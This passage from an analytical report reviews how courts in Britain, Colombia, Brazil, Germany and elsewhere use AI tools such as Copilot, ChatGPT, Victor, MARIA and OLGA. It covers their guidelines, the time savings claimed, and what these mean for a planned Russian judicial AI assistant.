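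The British tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed his use of AI anyway, writing in a 2025 ruling that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them for accuracy, and not used AI for legal research. He considered the case suitable because it was a procedural dispute about disclosing documents, he was deciding it on paper, and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. In a small part of the ruling, he gave the parties what they would need to know for an appeal. By the same reasoning, the warehouse dispute would be less suitable, because it depends on whether the court believes the engineer.

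Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in August 2024 that a judge in Cartagena had not violated the right to a fair process by using ChatGPT, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted it. The judge had asked the chatbot in 2023 about an autistic child's right to treatment without fees, and printed its answers in his ruling. The court also called for judges to be open about such use and for the judiciary to write guidelines.

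The Colombian judgment gives legal weight to whether the judge decided before consulting AI. That order also worked better in the Spanish experiment. A similar rule in Russia would need proof of when the judge decided. The planned log could help, but only if a higher court were allowed to read it.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts in 2025. They include principles on human oversight, transparency and auditing, but no country has to follow them. In the agency's earlier survey of 563 people who work in justice systems in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% reported that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. The respondents were not a random sample, so the gap between these shares matters more than the exact figures.

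### Results from foreign courts

Courts have published far more rules than results, and the results are mostly about speed. In 2018, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court and the University of Brasília began developing Victor, a system that sorts incoming appeals by the legal issues they raise. The court said sorting an appeal took an employee about 44 minutes and the software about five seconds, which makes the software more than 500 times as fast. If an employee spent five minutes checking each result, the whole process would be less than nine times as fast as sorting by hand. That would still save a lot of time, but sorting appeals is a much simpler task than summarising the arguments in them.

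Brazil's top courts have since adopted generative tools that do what Russia plans. In December 2024 the Supreme Federal Court introduced MARIA, which summarises judges' opinions and drafts the part of a ruling that reports the case. The Superior Court of Justice followed in February 2025 with STJ Logos, which also helps to analyse appeals. Neither court is known to have published how often these drafts leave out an argument or how much judges change them.

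In November 2023 Brazil's National Council of Justice opened an inquiry into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge attributed this to a mistake by a member of his staff. The case shows that judges may fail to check a ruling even when they are personally responsible for its text.

The German tool OLGA is closer to what Russia's busiest courts need. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart used it for thousands of nearly identical lawsuits by car owners over diesel emissions. OLGA searches the filings for details that distinguish one case from another, such as the type of engine, and groups similar cases so that the judge can deal with them together. The supplier, IBM, which developed OLGA with the court, says it cut processing time by more than half. That figure comes from cases in which most of the text repeats. A Russian court with hundreds of claims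 from one utility company might save as much time, but the figure is weak evidence of what OLGA would save on a 5,000-page file in a single dispute.

None of these results show whether judges noticed the software's mistakes, and the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan did not measure this either. China could add a great deal by publishing the results of its trial, since it is testing a similar assistant in a court system that also wants more uniform rulings. The programme Krasnov proposed for 2027–2028 would be a good opportunity for his court to measure whether judges notice mistakes, although every Russian court is supposed to have the assistants by then.
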